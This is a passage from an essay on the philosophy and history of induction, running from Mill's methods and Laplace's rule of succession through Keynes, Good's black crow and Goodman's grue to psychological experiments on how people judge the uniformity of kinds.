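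Mill then imagined the best evidence that history might offer instead. A country with a tariff is richer than two free-trading countries, and it shares half of its other advantages with one of them and half with the other. He argued that this would not prove the tariff made it richer, because the two sets of advantages might together explain its greater wealth even if neither could alone.

Suppose coal adds ten units of wealth, good harbours add ten, and a tariff takes away five. A protected country with both coal and harbours is 15 units ahead of a country with none of these things. Two free-trading countries, one with only coal and the other with only harbours, are each ten ahead. A politician who compares the protected country with the two free-trading ones will credit the tariff with making it rich, although the tariff made it five units poorer.

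Finding more rich countries with tariffs would not help, because wealth has countless causes and none is enough by itself. Mill also considered subtracting the effects of all the other causes and attributing whatever remained to the tariff. But an investigator would first have to know how large those effects were, and could not learn that by comparing nations.

Mill's argument that no suitable pair can exist is too strong. A difference in policy has causes, but they may be unrelated to the outcome being studied. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow found that two companies supplied water to the same streets south of the Thames. The Lambeth company had recently moved its intake upriver, away from the city's sewage, and the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not. Both companies served rich and poor households, and often a landlord had chosen the supplier years before.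 In the first seven weeks Snow counted 315 deaths for every 10,000 houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water, and 37 for every 10,000 with Lambeth water. Whole nations seldom adopt different policies for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so Mill's pessimism about tariffs was more reasonable than his general argument.

### Working from tendencies

Mill recommended deduction for the social sciences. Investigators should begin with what they know about human motives, work out the tendency of each cause separately, and combine the results. His main example was political economy, in which investigators work out what people would do if they wanted only to gain wealth, avoid work and enjoy luxuries now, and then correct the answer for people's other motives.

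Conclusions reached in this way hold only where their assumptions do. Mill complained that English economists took for granted a society of separate labourers, capitalists and landlords, all free to bargain. Their results did not apply to countries with slavery, or to India, where the state owned most of the land. But he thought it fairly easy to rework the argument with local assumptions in place of the English ones. An economist who knows why a conclusion holds in England can tell which facts about India would change it. He could not tell this merely from observing the result in a thousand English parishes.

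Mill did not trust deduction by itself. He thought that deduction and raw observation each quickly lose value as a subject becomes more complicated, but that agreement between them remains good evidence. On this view, historical cases check a conclusion reached in another way, so a few can be useful even where a great many could not have established the conclusion alone.

However, this check is often weak. Mill admitted that social scientists can seldom determine how large a tendency is. If a country with a tariff prospers, a free-trader can always say that other causes outweighed the harm, and if it stays poor, a protectionist can say that other causes outweighed the benefit. Historical evidence can't settle the dispute unless one of them says in advance how much difference the tariff should make.

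Mill's claims about combining causes are also somewhat in tension. He held that the effect of many social circumstances is exactly the sum of their separate effects. A few pages later he warned that a cause with a particular tendency in one nation may not have exactly the same tendency in another, because everything in a society influences everything else. He could reply that only the laws of individual psychology stay fixed, and that a tariff's tendency already depends on both these laws and local conditions. But then nobody could measure a tariff's effect in one country and simply add that figure to the effects of other causes in another.

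### Tides, weather and crowds

Mill compared the study of human nature with the theory of the tides. The pull of the sun and moon accounts for most of a tide, and scientists could calculate that part for any coast, even an unexplored one. The rest depends on things like the wind and the shape of the shore and sea bed, which nobody could fully measure or foresee, so predictions were roughly right. Mill said astronomy had once been in the same state, and had become exact when astronomers traced the small irregularities in the planets' motions to their causes.

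Tidal science has since moved some way in the same direction. From the late 1860s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and his colleagues developed a way of splitting a port's tidal record into a set of regular waves. Astronomy supplies the period of each wave, so only its height and timing have to come from the record. A year of readings is usually enough to predict the port's tides for many years ahead, without working out how the sea bed affects them. Wind still causes errors. In the storm of 31 January 1953 the North Sea rose more than two metres above the predicted tide on parts of the English and Dutch coasts.

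Mill believed that the weather, too, would be predictable if we knew all the circumstances and could do the calculations. Meteorologists now know the main physical laws and have computers to apply them, but detailed forecasts become useless after about two weeks because tiny errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow over time. A prediction can therefore fail even when forecasters know every kind of circumstance that matters, because they can't measure the amounts precisely enough.

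Mill thought that people are more like the tides. Everything that has happened to a person helps to form his character, so nobody can predict exactly what he will do. But many results that matter to governments depend mainly on circumstances that large numbers of people share. Mill said that a generalisation about such results is therefore certain for the mass of people, even though it is only probable for any one person.

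That is safe only while individual differences cancel out. Suppose a bank has 10,000 depositors, and each has a one per cent chance of withdrawing his savings on any given day. The manager can expect about 100 withdrawals a day, and if the depositors decide independently he will very rarely see more than 130. Then a rumour spreads that the bank is failing, and thousands come on the same morning. The manager could have learned very little about that morning from years of quiet days, because nothing had made the depositors act together on those days.

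### Where the list of candidates comes from

The method of difference requires two cases that differ in only one relevant circumstance, though they will always differ in irrelevant ones too. For example, the chemist saw the clear and the cloudy salt water at different times, with the moon in different positions. He ignores the moon because he already believes it has no effect on salt water. As Ducheyne notes, Mill's methods presuppose a finite list of possible causes that includes the true one.

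William Whewell, the Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, made a similar objection in an 1849 reply to Mill. He complained that Mill's methods take for granted the thing that is hardest to discover, which is how to reduce complicated facts to something like A B C and a b c.

One of Mill's own examples supports Whewell. Lavoisier heated mercury in a closed vessel and found that the mercury gained weight while the air in the vessel lost some. Earlier chemists had heated metals in the open many times and noticed that they became heavier. Most had never thought of weighing the air, so they would not have included it among the circumstances that Mill represents with letters.

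Mill answered that Whewell had confused invention with proof. He said that logic has to provide rules for judging inductive arguments, as the rules of the syllogism do for deductive ones, but doesn't have to supply the ideas for the arguments.

This is a fair reply to the complaint that his methods can't make discoveries, but the proof also depends on the list. In an old joke, a man gets drunk on whisky and soda, then on brandy and soda, then on gin and soda, and gives up soda. He applied the method of agreement correctly, but he listed the drinks by name and left out the alcohol, a mistake he could not have found by following Mill's rules. As with Hume's single careful experiment, two cases are enough only because the chemist knows from earlier work what belongs on the list.

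### Counting as the foundation

The method of difference also depends on the assumption that a had a cause. Mill held that people learned the law of causation by simple enumeration, not by intuition. He admitted that this seemed inconsistent, because he thought the same method so weak in the case of crows.

Mill replied in chapter 21 that enumeration becomes safer as a generalisation becomes wider. If we know of no exceptions to a rule, we can conclude that there are none only if we have reason to think we would have heard of them. We have no such assurance about crows in unexplored countries. But the law of causation applies to every event, so exceptions have had every opportunity to appear, and Mill thought that none had.

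Mill's argument has some force, because the law of causation has been applied in far more varied conditions than any rule about birds. But his count of cases is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1872 nobody could explain most changes in the weather, or why one child in a family fell ill and another stayed well. Mill attributed these to undiscovered causes, as Hume did with the stopped clock, so he could hardly have found an exception.

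Mill became more cautious as he revised the book. Ducheyne shows that early editions called some inductions absolutely certain, and that later ones called them "quite certain". By 1872 Mill wrote that in matters of evidence "we neither require, nor can attain, the absolute", and that we should treat such laws as universal only provisionally. He also declined to extend the law of causation with any confidence to distant regions of the stars, where conditions might be quite unlike ours. But if radioactive decay is an exception to that law, it was happening in ordinary rocks throughout his lifetime, and nobody could have noticed it through everyday experience.

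A chemist doesn't need a universal law to trust the experiment with silver nitrate. Mill himself remarked that nature need only be uniform in the class of phenomena that an induction concerns. Here the chemist needs to believe only that white solids don't form in clear salt water for no reason, and chemists have plenty of evidence for that. This defence is better than the one in chapter 21, and it holds even if atoms decay for no reason.

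This still doesn't answer Hume, since the chemists' evidence also comes from the past. The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre, whom Ducheyne cites, thinks Mill never really grasped Hume's problem.

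## What probability theory says about counting cases, 1774–1967

Hume and Mill tried to explain why more cases sometimes help, but neither worked out how much confidence a given number of cases should produce. In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an answer that philosophers now call the rule of succession.

### Laplace's rule

Suppose somebody throws a drawing pin *n* times and it lands point up every time. Beforehand, she had no idea how often such pins land point up, so she treated every proportion, from never to always, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, where a prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence.

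A picture from Thomas Bayes's 1763 essay helps to work out the chance that the pin will land point up again. A red ball is rolled onto a table so that it is equally likely to stop anywhere between the left and right edges. Its position represents the unknown proportion of throws that land point up, which is higher the further right the ball stops. Each throw of the pin is represented by a white ball rolled in the same way, which counts as point up if it stops to the left of the red one.

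The first *n* white balls all stop to the left of the red ball only if the red ball is the furthest right of the *n* + 1 balls. Each ball is equally likely to be furthest right, so this has probability 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability that *n* + 1 white balls all stop to the left is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of one more success after *n* successes is the second probability divided by the first, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

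Under the rule of succession, if every trial so far has succeeded, the probability that the next will succeed is two-thirds after one trial, 11/12 after ten, and 101/102, or about 99 per cent, after a hundred. Zabell (1989) gives the general form, in which the probability of another success after *r* successes in *m* trials is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2).

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took the earth to be 5,000 years old, which gave 1,826,213 sunrises so far and a one in 1,826,215 chance that the sun would not rise tomorrow. But, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, he immediately added that this figure was only for someone who knew nothing else about sunrises. Anyone who understood the mechanism should be far more confident that the sun would rise.

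The answer also depends on what we mean by knowing nothing. Suppose an island has two crows, each either black or grey. If we treat the possible numbers of black crows (none, one or two) as equally likely, as Laplace's method does, then after we see one black crow, the other has a two-thirds chance of being black. We could instead treat the four possible arrangements as equally likely: both black, only the first, only the second, or neither. Then the second crow's chance of being black is one half whatever colour the first is, and on a larger island the next crow's chance would still be one half after a thousand black ones. Afshar and Sunehag (2013), in *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox*, note that nobody who starts from this second kind of uniformity can learn by induction. So anyone who learns from counting crows has already assumed that crows tend to be alike.

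Keynes rejected Laplace's rule altogether in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He pointed out that if an event fails to happen on the only occasion when it could have, the rule gives it a one-third chance of happening on the next. Suppose we draw one ball from a bag and it is white. By the rule, the next ball has a one-third chance of being red, and the same chance of being blue, green or yellow, which adds up to more than one. Fixing a list of colours in advance avoids this, but then the probabilities depend on how many colours are on the list.

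The statistician Karl Pearson had defended the uniform prior by arguing that, in our experience, unknown proportions don't cluster around any particular value. Keynes replied that nobody thinks the proportion of people who have red hair, or are called Jones, is as likely to be above half as below it. Pearson had also calculated that if ten people in a sample of 100 have a disease, the number in a second sample of 100 is as likely as not to fall between 7.85 and 13.71. Keynes objected that this ignored how the samples were chosen. Pearson's range is sensible if both are random samples from the same population, but it could be badly wrong if the first comes from a city and the second from a remote village.

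### From the next case to every case

Laplace's rule gives much less support to a universal claim. Suppose a class has *N* members, and the *n* that somebody has examined all agree. For the rest to agree too, the next one must agree, then the one after that, and so on to the last. The probability of this is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

because each denominator cancels with the numerator that follows it.

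If there are a million crows and the first 100 are black, the next one has a 99 per cent chance of being black. But the chance that all million are black is only 101/1,000,001, or about 0.01 per cent. Somebody would have to inspect about half a million crows, all of them black, to raise that chance to 50 per cent. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad published this result in 1918. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) quotes a later summary by the statistician Harold Jeffreys that a general rule would never become highly probable "until nearly the whole of the class had been sampled".

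The low figure comes mainly from the prior, so it doesn't show that counting is almost useless for establishing general laws. There are 1,000,001 possible numbers of black crows, from none to a million, and a uniform prior gives each the same probability. "All crows are black" therefore starts at about one in a million, the same as "exactly 417,212 crows are black". Observing a hundred black crows makes "all crows are black" about a hundred times more probable, but still very improbable. A chemist asking whether all samples of a metal share a melting point would not start with such a low prior.

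In 1921 Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the general law a substantial probability of its own at the start, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane used a similar idea in 1932. Suppose there is an even chance that some law makes all crows black, and that otherwise Laplace's uniform prior applies. A run of 100 black crows is certain if the law holds but has a probability of only 1/101 if it doesn't. After such a run, the law is 101 times as probable as the alternative, or about 99 per cent probable. If the law had started at 1 per cent, the same run would have raised it to about 50 per cent.

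The same hundred crows can therefore leave the general claim with a probability of one in ten thousand or 99 per cent, depending on what people believed before they counted. Those prior beliefs also affect predictions about the next case. If the law starts with an even chance of being true, the probability that the next crow is not black is one in 10,404, compared with one in 102 under Laplace's rule. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, think that rules like Haldane's fit common sense better than Laplace's. The mathematics doesn't determine which prior to start with, and people usually draw on what they know about how uniform a kind of thing tends to be.

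### Carnap's zero

If a class has no limit, (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) shrinks to zero as *N* grows, however many cases somebody has examined. In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a system of inductive logic with the same problem, in which a universal law about infinitely many things has a probability of zero on any finite amount of evidence. Logicians have kept trying to repair this. For example, *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (Holm, 2013) proposed a correction that lets the probability rise above zero as uniform evidence accumulates.

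Carnap's own answer was that we don't need laws to be probable. In his example, an engineer who relies on a law of physics to build a bridge needs the law to hold only for that bridge, or for the bridges he will build in his lifetime, not everywhere in the universe for all time. Carnap therefore measured the reliability of a law by the probability that the next instance will agree with it, which can be close to one.

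That may be enough for the engineer, but it does not measure whether the law is true, since a law with rare exceptions is false even though its next instance will very probably agree with it. The engineer also has to treat the next bridge as another case of the same sort. If he uses a new alloy or builds in the Arctic, he needs some reason to think the earlier bridges are still a guide.

In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka avoided Carnap's zero probability by assigning probabilities first to the possible lists of which kinds of thing exist. "There are no grey crows" can then start with a positive probability, which agreeing cases can increase.

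### Jevons, Fowler and the ballot-box

Two Victorian logicians had already argued over whether any induction could be certain. Jevons wrote in 1873, in *The Principles of Science*, that "No inductive conclusions are more than probable". He thought scientists reason backwards from events to the laws that probably produced them, and he compared events to balls coming out of a vast ballot-box.

Thomas Fowler, professor of logic at Oxford, disagreed with Jevons. In the 1876 edition of *The Elements of Inductive Logic*, he argued that inductions established by the method of difference could be as certain as any human knowledge. He asked whether the law of gravitation was any less certain than Pythagoras's theorem, and he wanted Jevons, who taught in Manchester, to give the exact probability that gravity was acting there as well as in Oxford. He also pointed out that Jevons had said a tossed penny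 would certainly land on one of its flat sides.

Fowler's best argument was that nature is far more uniform than a ballot-box. Somebody puts the balls in by hand, perhaps on a whim, and the colour of one has no connection with the colour of another. A chemist trusts a single sample because he believes that samples of the same substance are alike, and the ballot-box model leaves this belief out.

He was less convincing about certainty. He conceded that predictions assume that the general course of nature won't change, but replied that deduction also rests on assumptions, such as the reliability of our memory. This is a fair answer to a sceptic who doubts everything, but a law can also turn out to be wrong without any change in nature. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law of gravitation allowed. Albert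 Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, which implies that Newton's law is only very nearly true, although pennies still fall as Fowler expected.

Keynes complained that Jevons gave any hypothesis an even chance of being true when he had no information about it. For example, a book inside a parcel can't have an even chance of being red, an even chance of being blue and an even chance of being green.

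### Keynes on varied cases

Keynes looked for better starting probabilities in what he called analogy. The positive analogy between a set of cases is everything they have in common, and the negative analogy is the ways they differ. He thought Hume's hundred eggs were too much alike, and that Hume should have varied where they came from and the time of year.

If all the eggs someone has eaten came from one farm in June, they share a farm and a month as well as being eggs, and either might be the reason they tasted good. An egg from another farm in January tests both possibilities at once, so it can be more informative than another hundred from the first farm. Keynes thought new cases were valuable only because they might remove such extra resemblances.

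If we knew exactly how the eggs differed, we would not need to count them. Usually we don't know, and each new egg may differ from the rest in some way we haven't noticed. So the number of cases matters most when we know little about them. Keynes called relying on repetition "a last resort" in an advanced science, but said that people sometimes have to begin with it.

He also worked out conditions under which repetition alone can make a generalisation almost certain. The generalisation must start with some probability above zero, and if it is false, each new case must have at least some fixed chance of being an exception. Suppose its starting probability is 1 per cent and, if it is false, each case has a one in ten chance of being an exception. A false generalisation would then have about a one in 38,000 chance of producing 100 agreeing cases in a row, so seeing such a run raises the generalisation's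 probability to 99.7 per cent. If the chance of an exception is only one in a thousand, such a run is likely even if the generalisation is false, and its probability rises only to 1.1 per cent.

The suction pump shows why varied cases help to meet the second condition. Trials at 20 feet could not have turned up an exception, but a trial at 40 feet was certain to. The condition can also fail because exceptions are rare. Broad (1944) noted that a long run of agreement need not be improbable if a very large class contains only a few exceptions. If one counter in a bag of a million is black and the rest are white, someone who draws 100,000 times, putting the counter back each time, has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only white ones.

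Keynes insisted that a failed prediction does not show that the reasoning behind it was bad. He retold a story from the anthropologist James Frazer about Polish farmers who began using iron ploughshares, had several bad harvests, blamed the iron and went back to wood. Keynes thought their conclusion might have been reasonable on the evidence they had. By his own standard that evidence was weak, because the bad years could also have shared poor weather. The farmers would have learned more by looking at the harvests of neighbours who had kept wooden ploughs.

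### The weight of evidence

A probability does not show how much evidence supports it. By Laplace's rule, an untested drawing pin has a one-half chance of landing point up, and so does one that has landed point up in 500 of 1,000 throws. If each pin lands point up on its next throw, the probability rises to two-thirds for the first pin but only to 0.5005 for the second.

Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New relevant evidence always adds weight, even if it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. This explains how the 500 failures and 500 successes can be worth having, even though they leave the probability unchanged.

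Weights are often hard to compare, though. A thousand summer journeys give a lot of weight to the commuter's forecast for another summer day. How much they add to her forecast for September depends on how much the season matters, which she may not know. Keynes could compare the weights of two arguments only in special cases, such as when both have the same conclusion and one includes all the other's evidence plus some more. He admitted he was unsure how important the idea of weight was.

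### Limited variety

Keynes still had to explain why a generalisation should start with any probability above zero. He argued that the properties we observe, however numerous, come from a limited number of underlying ones. The density, melting point and chemical behaviour of gallium, for example, all depend on the structure of its atoms. If observable properties fall into a finite number of groups, each with a common underlying source, two properties we find together have at least some chance of belonging to the same group, and so of always occurring together. Philosophers call this assumption the postulate of limited independent variety.

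The first objection to Keynes's postulate is that we may have no good reason to believe it. Keynes argued that it needs only some initial probability, because the repetition we find in the world can then make it more probable without circular reasoning. But he could not fully justify even that initial probability. He suggested that we perceive directly that the objects of our experience are of the kind the postulate describes, but conceded that the postulate did not seem self-evident. Frank Ramsey, a younger philosopher at Cambridge, wrote in 1926 that he could not perceive the logical relations of probability on which Keynes's whole theory depended.

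The postulate is also not enough to support universal laws, because the same observable property can have different underlying causes. Two white powders may look identical although only one is poisonous. Keynes did not know what could justify ruling this out. He suggested that perhaps we should conclude only that any given A is probably B, not that the law "all A are B" is probably true. Carnap reached a similar position more than twenty years later.

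A third difficulty is that the postulate can't explain why gallium needs fewer cases than crows. It requires only that the number of groups be finite, and that number could be ten or ten billion. Keynes accepted that we therefore can't calculate how many cases a generalisation needs. To see why one sample of gallium is enough, we have to know that samples of an element vary very little, and we can't learn that from any postulate about the world in general.

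Keynes thought limited variety went with another assumption, that each part of a system has its own separate effect, which stays the same whatever surrounds it. Mill had assumed this about forces. If every new combination obeyed a law of its own, nature could be perfectly uniform and we would still learn nothing about new combinations from old ones. Keynes was wary of relying on such assumptions in economics. In 1939 he reviewed the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's statistical study of investment, and objected that its method required all other relevant economic conditions to stay the same throughout the period.

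### When a black crow counts against the rule

The British statistician I. J. Good (1967) showed in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* that a black crow can be evidence against the claim that all crows are black.

Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow.

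In the first world the chance of picking a black crow was 100 in 1,000,100, or about one in 10,000. In the second it was 1,000 in 1,001,001, or about one in 1,000. Picking a black crow therefore favours the second world by about ten to one. If we thought at first that the two worlds were equally likely, the probability that all crows are black has fallen from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The bird counts against the generalisation because crows are much more common in the world that contains the exception. A bird picked at random from the crows alone would be certain to be black in the first world and would have a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being black in the second, so a black crow would slightly favour the first world. We therefore can't tell how much a case supports a generalisation, or whether it supports it at all, without knowing how the case was found.

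Good's title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All crows are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a crow". If every agreeing case supports a generalisation, a white shoe supports the second statement and therefore the first, which seems absurd. Good answered the puzzle by denying that agreeing cases always give support.

Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good's example depended on extra information about the two worlds. He thought it undeniable that a black crow, considered entirely by itself, supports the generalisation. Good answered in 1968 by imagining a newborn baby who has no experience but starts with beliefs that make it react to a black crow as someone who knew about the two worlds would.

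The example of the baby is a good reply to Hempel because starting probabilities can have the same effect as background information, as Afshar and Sunehag explain. Hempel would have to exclude what people have learned about crows and also use completely unbiased starting probabilities, and there is no agreement on what those would be. The usual candidate treats every complete arrangement of the world as equally likely, but someone who started from it would learn nothing about the next crow, however many black ones they had seen.

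## How people judge the uniformity of a kind, 1955–2025

People can learn from counting cases only if they already expect the members of a class to be somewhat alike. Since the 1950s, philosophers and psychologists have studied how strongly people expect such likeness in different kinds of thing, and where the expectation comes from.

### Grue and the bags of marbles

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that we also have to choose the respects in which we expect things to be alike. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same number of agreeing cases, yet if the second is true, emeralds first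 dug up in 2050 will be blue. Goodman thought we ignore grue because people have long made predictions with "green" and never with "grue". That describes our habits well, but it doesn't show that they will keep working.

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) retells another of Goodman's examples, in which someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each holds either only black marbles or only white ones. If she then draws one black marble from a new bag, she can be fairly confident that all the marbles in it are black. If the earlier bags had held mixtures, she could have concluded very little from the same marble.

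Goodman called "each bag in this stack is all one colour" an overhypothesis. An overhypothesis is a general belief about how uniform a kind of thing is in a given property, and it determines how much we can learn from one case.

Suppose the next bag yields a green marble, a colour she hasn't seen before. She would predict more green if she had learned that each bag is uniform, but would have no idea what to expect if she had learned only that every bag is either all black or all white. Lecoq de Boisbaudran could reason about gallium in the same way as someone who had learned that each bag is uniform, since he knew that pure samples of each other metal agree in density, even though those metals' densities differ from gallium's.

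An overhypothesis is more specific than Hume's principle that like objects in like circumstances behave alike, because it applies to a particular kind and property. It can therefore explain why a physicist can generalise from one fluorine atom but not from one solar system. It also means that nobody generalises about a bag from one marble alone, because all the marbles in the earlier bags are also evidence.

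### An imaginary island

In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) tested whether people reason like this. They asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a college statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known island in the Pacific.

The explorer sees a new bird, the shreeble, which is blue and nests in a eucalyptus tree. He meets a brown, obese man from a tribe called the Barratos. He also finds a very rare element, floridium, which burns with a green flame and conducts electricity. For each of these six properties, the students estimated the percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or samples of floridium on the island that would have it, and gave their reasons. Some students read about one example of each kind, some about three and some about 20, and all the examples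 of a kind had the same properties.

For the tribe's colour and the two properties of floridium, the most common estimate was 100 per cent, even after a single example. The students were more cautious about the birds and the tribe's weight. On average, 20 examples persuaded them less in these cases than one example did in the others.

The table shows how many students said the kind was uniform in the property and how many said it varied. Most of the rest only restated what the explorer had seen. The last column combines all three sample sizes.

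| What the explorer observed | Said the kind was uniform | Said it varied | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 6 | 94% |
| Barratos are brown | 31 | 8 | 94% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 19 | 84% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 22 | 81% |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 31 | 58% |

More examples raised the estimates only where few students thought the kind was uniform. The increase was clear only for the tribe's obesity, and for the blue birds it could easily have been due to chance. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, nine of them about the birds or the tribe's weight.

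Some students who expected variation named a circumstance that might cause it, such as the bird's sex or a genetic mistake. Others attributed the variation to chance. People can therefore expect exceptions without believing that a particular circumstance explains them.

The students gave their reasons after their estimates, so they may only have been justifying guesses made on other grounds. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing how uniform a group seemed. 115 Michigan students watched videos of a student making choices, for example between classical and rock music, and guessed how many of 100 others had chosen the same. Some had first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at that student's university, which drew attention to how alike its students were. Those who had made lists generalised more from the one student's choices than those who had not.

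### Why expected variation should matter

Thagard and Nisbett (1982) had already argued in *Variability and confirmation* that beliefs about variation are a large part of the answer to Mill's question. They held that how strongly a case confirms a generalisation depends on how much we expect things of that kind to vary in the property in question.

This is close to what Mill wrote about swans and Pliny's headless men. Nisbett and colleagues point out, though, that large samples also depend on a belief about uniformity. Anyone who generalises from a thousand cases has to assume that those cases resemble a random sample of the whole class. The commuter's summer journeys did not, so she could not use them to predict September.

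The belief in uniformity can also be wrong. Graphite conducts electricity well and diamond hardly at all, although both are pure carbon, yet Nisbett and colleagues gave electrical conductivity as an example of a property that either all samples of an element have or none do. A student who tested one diamond and generalised as confidently as these students did about floridium would be wrong about carbon. Norton, too, objects to treating the uniformity of natural kinds as a general rule.

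### One number for uniformity

Kemp and colleagues turned Goodman's idea into a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to beliefs at more than one level and revises them all as evidence comes in. Lower-level beliefs are about the proportion of black marbles in a particular bag, and higher-level beliefs are about how uniform bags are in general.

If the two colours are equally common across the whole stack, a single number, *a*, can represent how uniform we expect the bags to be. Before anyone draws from a bag, its proportion *p* of black marbles has a symmetric Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *a*), with density proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*a* − 1).

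When *a* is 1, every proportion *p* is equally likely. When *a* is close to zero, almost all the probability lies near *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, so we expect nearly every bag to be almost all one colour. When *a* is large, most of the probability lies near *p* = 1/2, so we expect most bags to contain a mix of colours.

If somebody has drawn *n* marbles from a large bag and all were black, the probability that the next is black is

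(*n* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*)

It is as if she had seen *a* black marbles and *a* white ones before she started. The larger this imaginary sample is, the more real marbles she needs to outweigh it. To reach a probability of 0.99, *n* has to be at least 98 times *a*.

| Value of *a* | What we expect of a bag | Chance the next is black after one black marble | Black marbles needed to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
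| 0.01 | Almost all one colour | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | Any proportion equally likely | 0.67 | 98 |
| 10 | Close to half and half | 0.52 | 980 |

The middle row is Laplace's rule of succession. With the same calculation, we may need one case or nearly a thousand, depending on how uniform we expect the kind to be.

The difference is even greater for a claim about every member. If a bag holds a million marbles and the first is black, the probability that all of them are black is about 87 per cent when *a* is 0.01 and about two in a million when *a* is 1.

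### Learning how uniform things are

Choosing a small value of *a* for metals and a larger one for birds would describe the difference between them without explaining it. The hierarchical model lets us learn the value from other things of the same general sort.

Suppose we think 0.01, 1 and 10 are equally likely values of *a*. If we draw one black marble from a new bag, the chance that the next is black is about 73 per cent, the average of the three chances in the table.

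Suppose that before opening the new bag we draw two marbles from each of ten others, and every pair matches. The chance of a matching pair is 0.99 if *a* is 0.01, 0.67 if it is 1 and 0.52 if it is 10. The chance of ten matching pairs is therefore about 0.91, 0.017 and 0.0016 respectively. This raises the probability that *a* is 0.01 from one third to about 98 per cent.

If we draw one black marble from the new bag, the chance that the next is black is now 98 per cent, up from 73 per cent, although we have seen no more of that bag than before. If only five of the ten pairs had matched, the chance would have been about 58 per cent.

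The number of cases still matters, but so does where they come from. Kemp and colleagues simulated what the model would learn from 64 marbles spread over different numbers of bags, each containing only one colour. It learned most about uniformity from two marbles in each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it could make confident predictions about those bags but not about bags in general. One marble from each of 64 bags was no use, because a single marble can't show whether a bag is mixed. By the same reasoning, a naturalist who wants to know whether birds of one species usually share a colour should learn more from two birds from each of 32 species than from 32 birds from each of two.

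Kemp and colleagues then tried the model on the island experiment, giving it data on 20 imaginary tribes with 20 observed members each. Half the tribes were entirely brown and half entirely white, while the proportion of obese people in each tribe ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. After one brown, obese member of a new tribe, the model estimated that 99 per cent of that tribe were brown. It needed many more cases before it predicted that most of the tribe were obese. The students' answers followed a similar pattern. A version that could not learn about uniformity from other tribes estimated 75 per cent for both properties.

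Kemp and colleagues made up the 20 tribes, which weakens the support for the model. They showed that suitable experience could lead to judgements like the students', but not that the students had had such experience.

An experiment with toddlers is better evidence, because the researchers controlled part of what the children learned. In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues reported training 17-month-olds for eight weeks with two objects from each of four invented categories. Objects in the same category shared a name and a shape but differed in colour, texture and size. Afterwards the children saw an unfamiliar object with a new name and chose which of three others was the same kind of thing. They picked the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a repeat; guessing would have given 33 per cent. Children of 19 months don't normally do this. Two examples of each category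 had been enough for them to learn to use shape to judge what belonged to a new category.

When Kemp and colleagues gave their model similar information, it also favoured shape. But it did not explain why children who had the same training without the names did not extend the pattern to new categories. According to the model, they should have learned just as much, provided they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggested that the children may not have understood this, or that names may have a special role that the model leaves out.

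### What the model takes for granted

People who judge how uniform a kind is from their experience of other kinds have to decide which ones to use. For example, experience with bags of marbles is a poor guide to bags of mixed sweets. This is the same reference class problem that arises with journeys, applied to kinds.

Kemp and colleagues partly solved this problem with a larger model that sorts categories into groups as it learns. Given two kinds of solid object and two kinds of substance, the model put the objects in one group and the substances in another. It then predicted that a new solid object would have the same shape as others of its kind, and that a new substance would have the same material as others of its kind.

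The model can help us learn how uniform a kind is in a property, but we still have to choose the properties, so grue remains a difficulty. Kemp and colleagues chose in advance to record properties such as shape, material and solidity. Somebody who recorded whether emeralds were grue could use the same mathematics and conclude that they are uniformly grue. The user also has to supply some starting probabilities for *a*. Kemp and colleagues accept that any account of induction has to begin with some knowledge, and hope that the knowledge their approach requires will be simple enough that nobody objects to it.

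### When people are too confident

The island experiment shows that people use their beliefs about uniformity, but they can hold those beliefs without good grounds. In 1980, the psychologists George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed undergraduates at Princeton and Rutgers, two universities in New Jersey, videos of students making choices. Half of the viewers at each university thought the students in the videos were from Princeton, and half thought they were from Rutgers. Viewers generalised more from one student's choice when they believed the student was at the other university.

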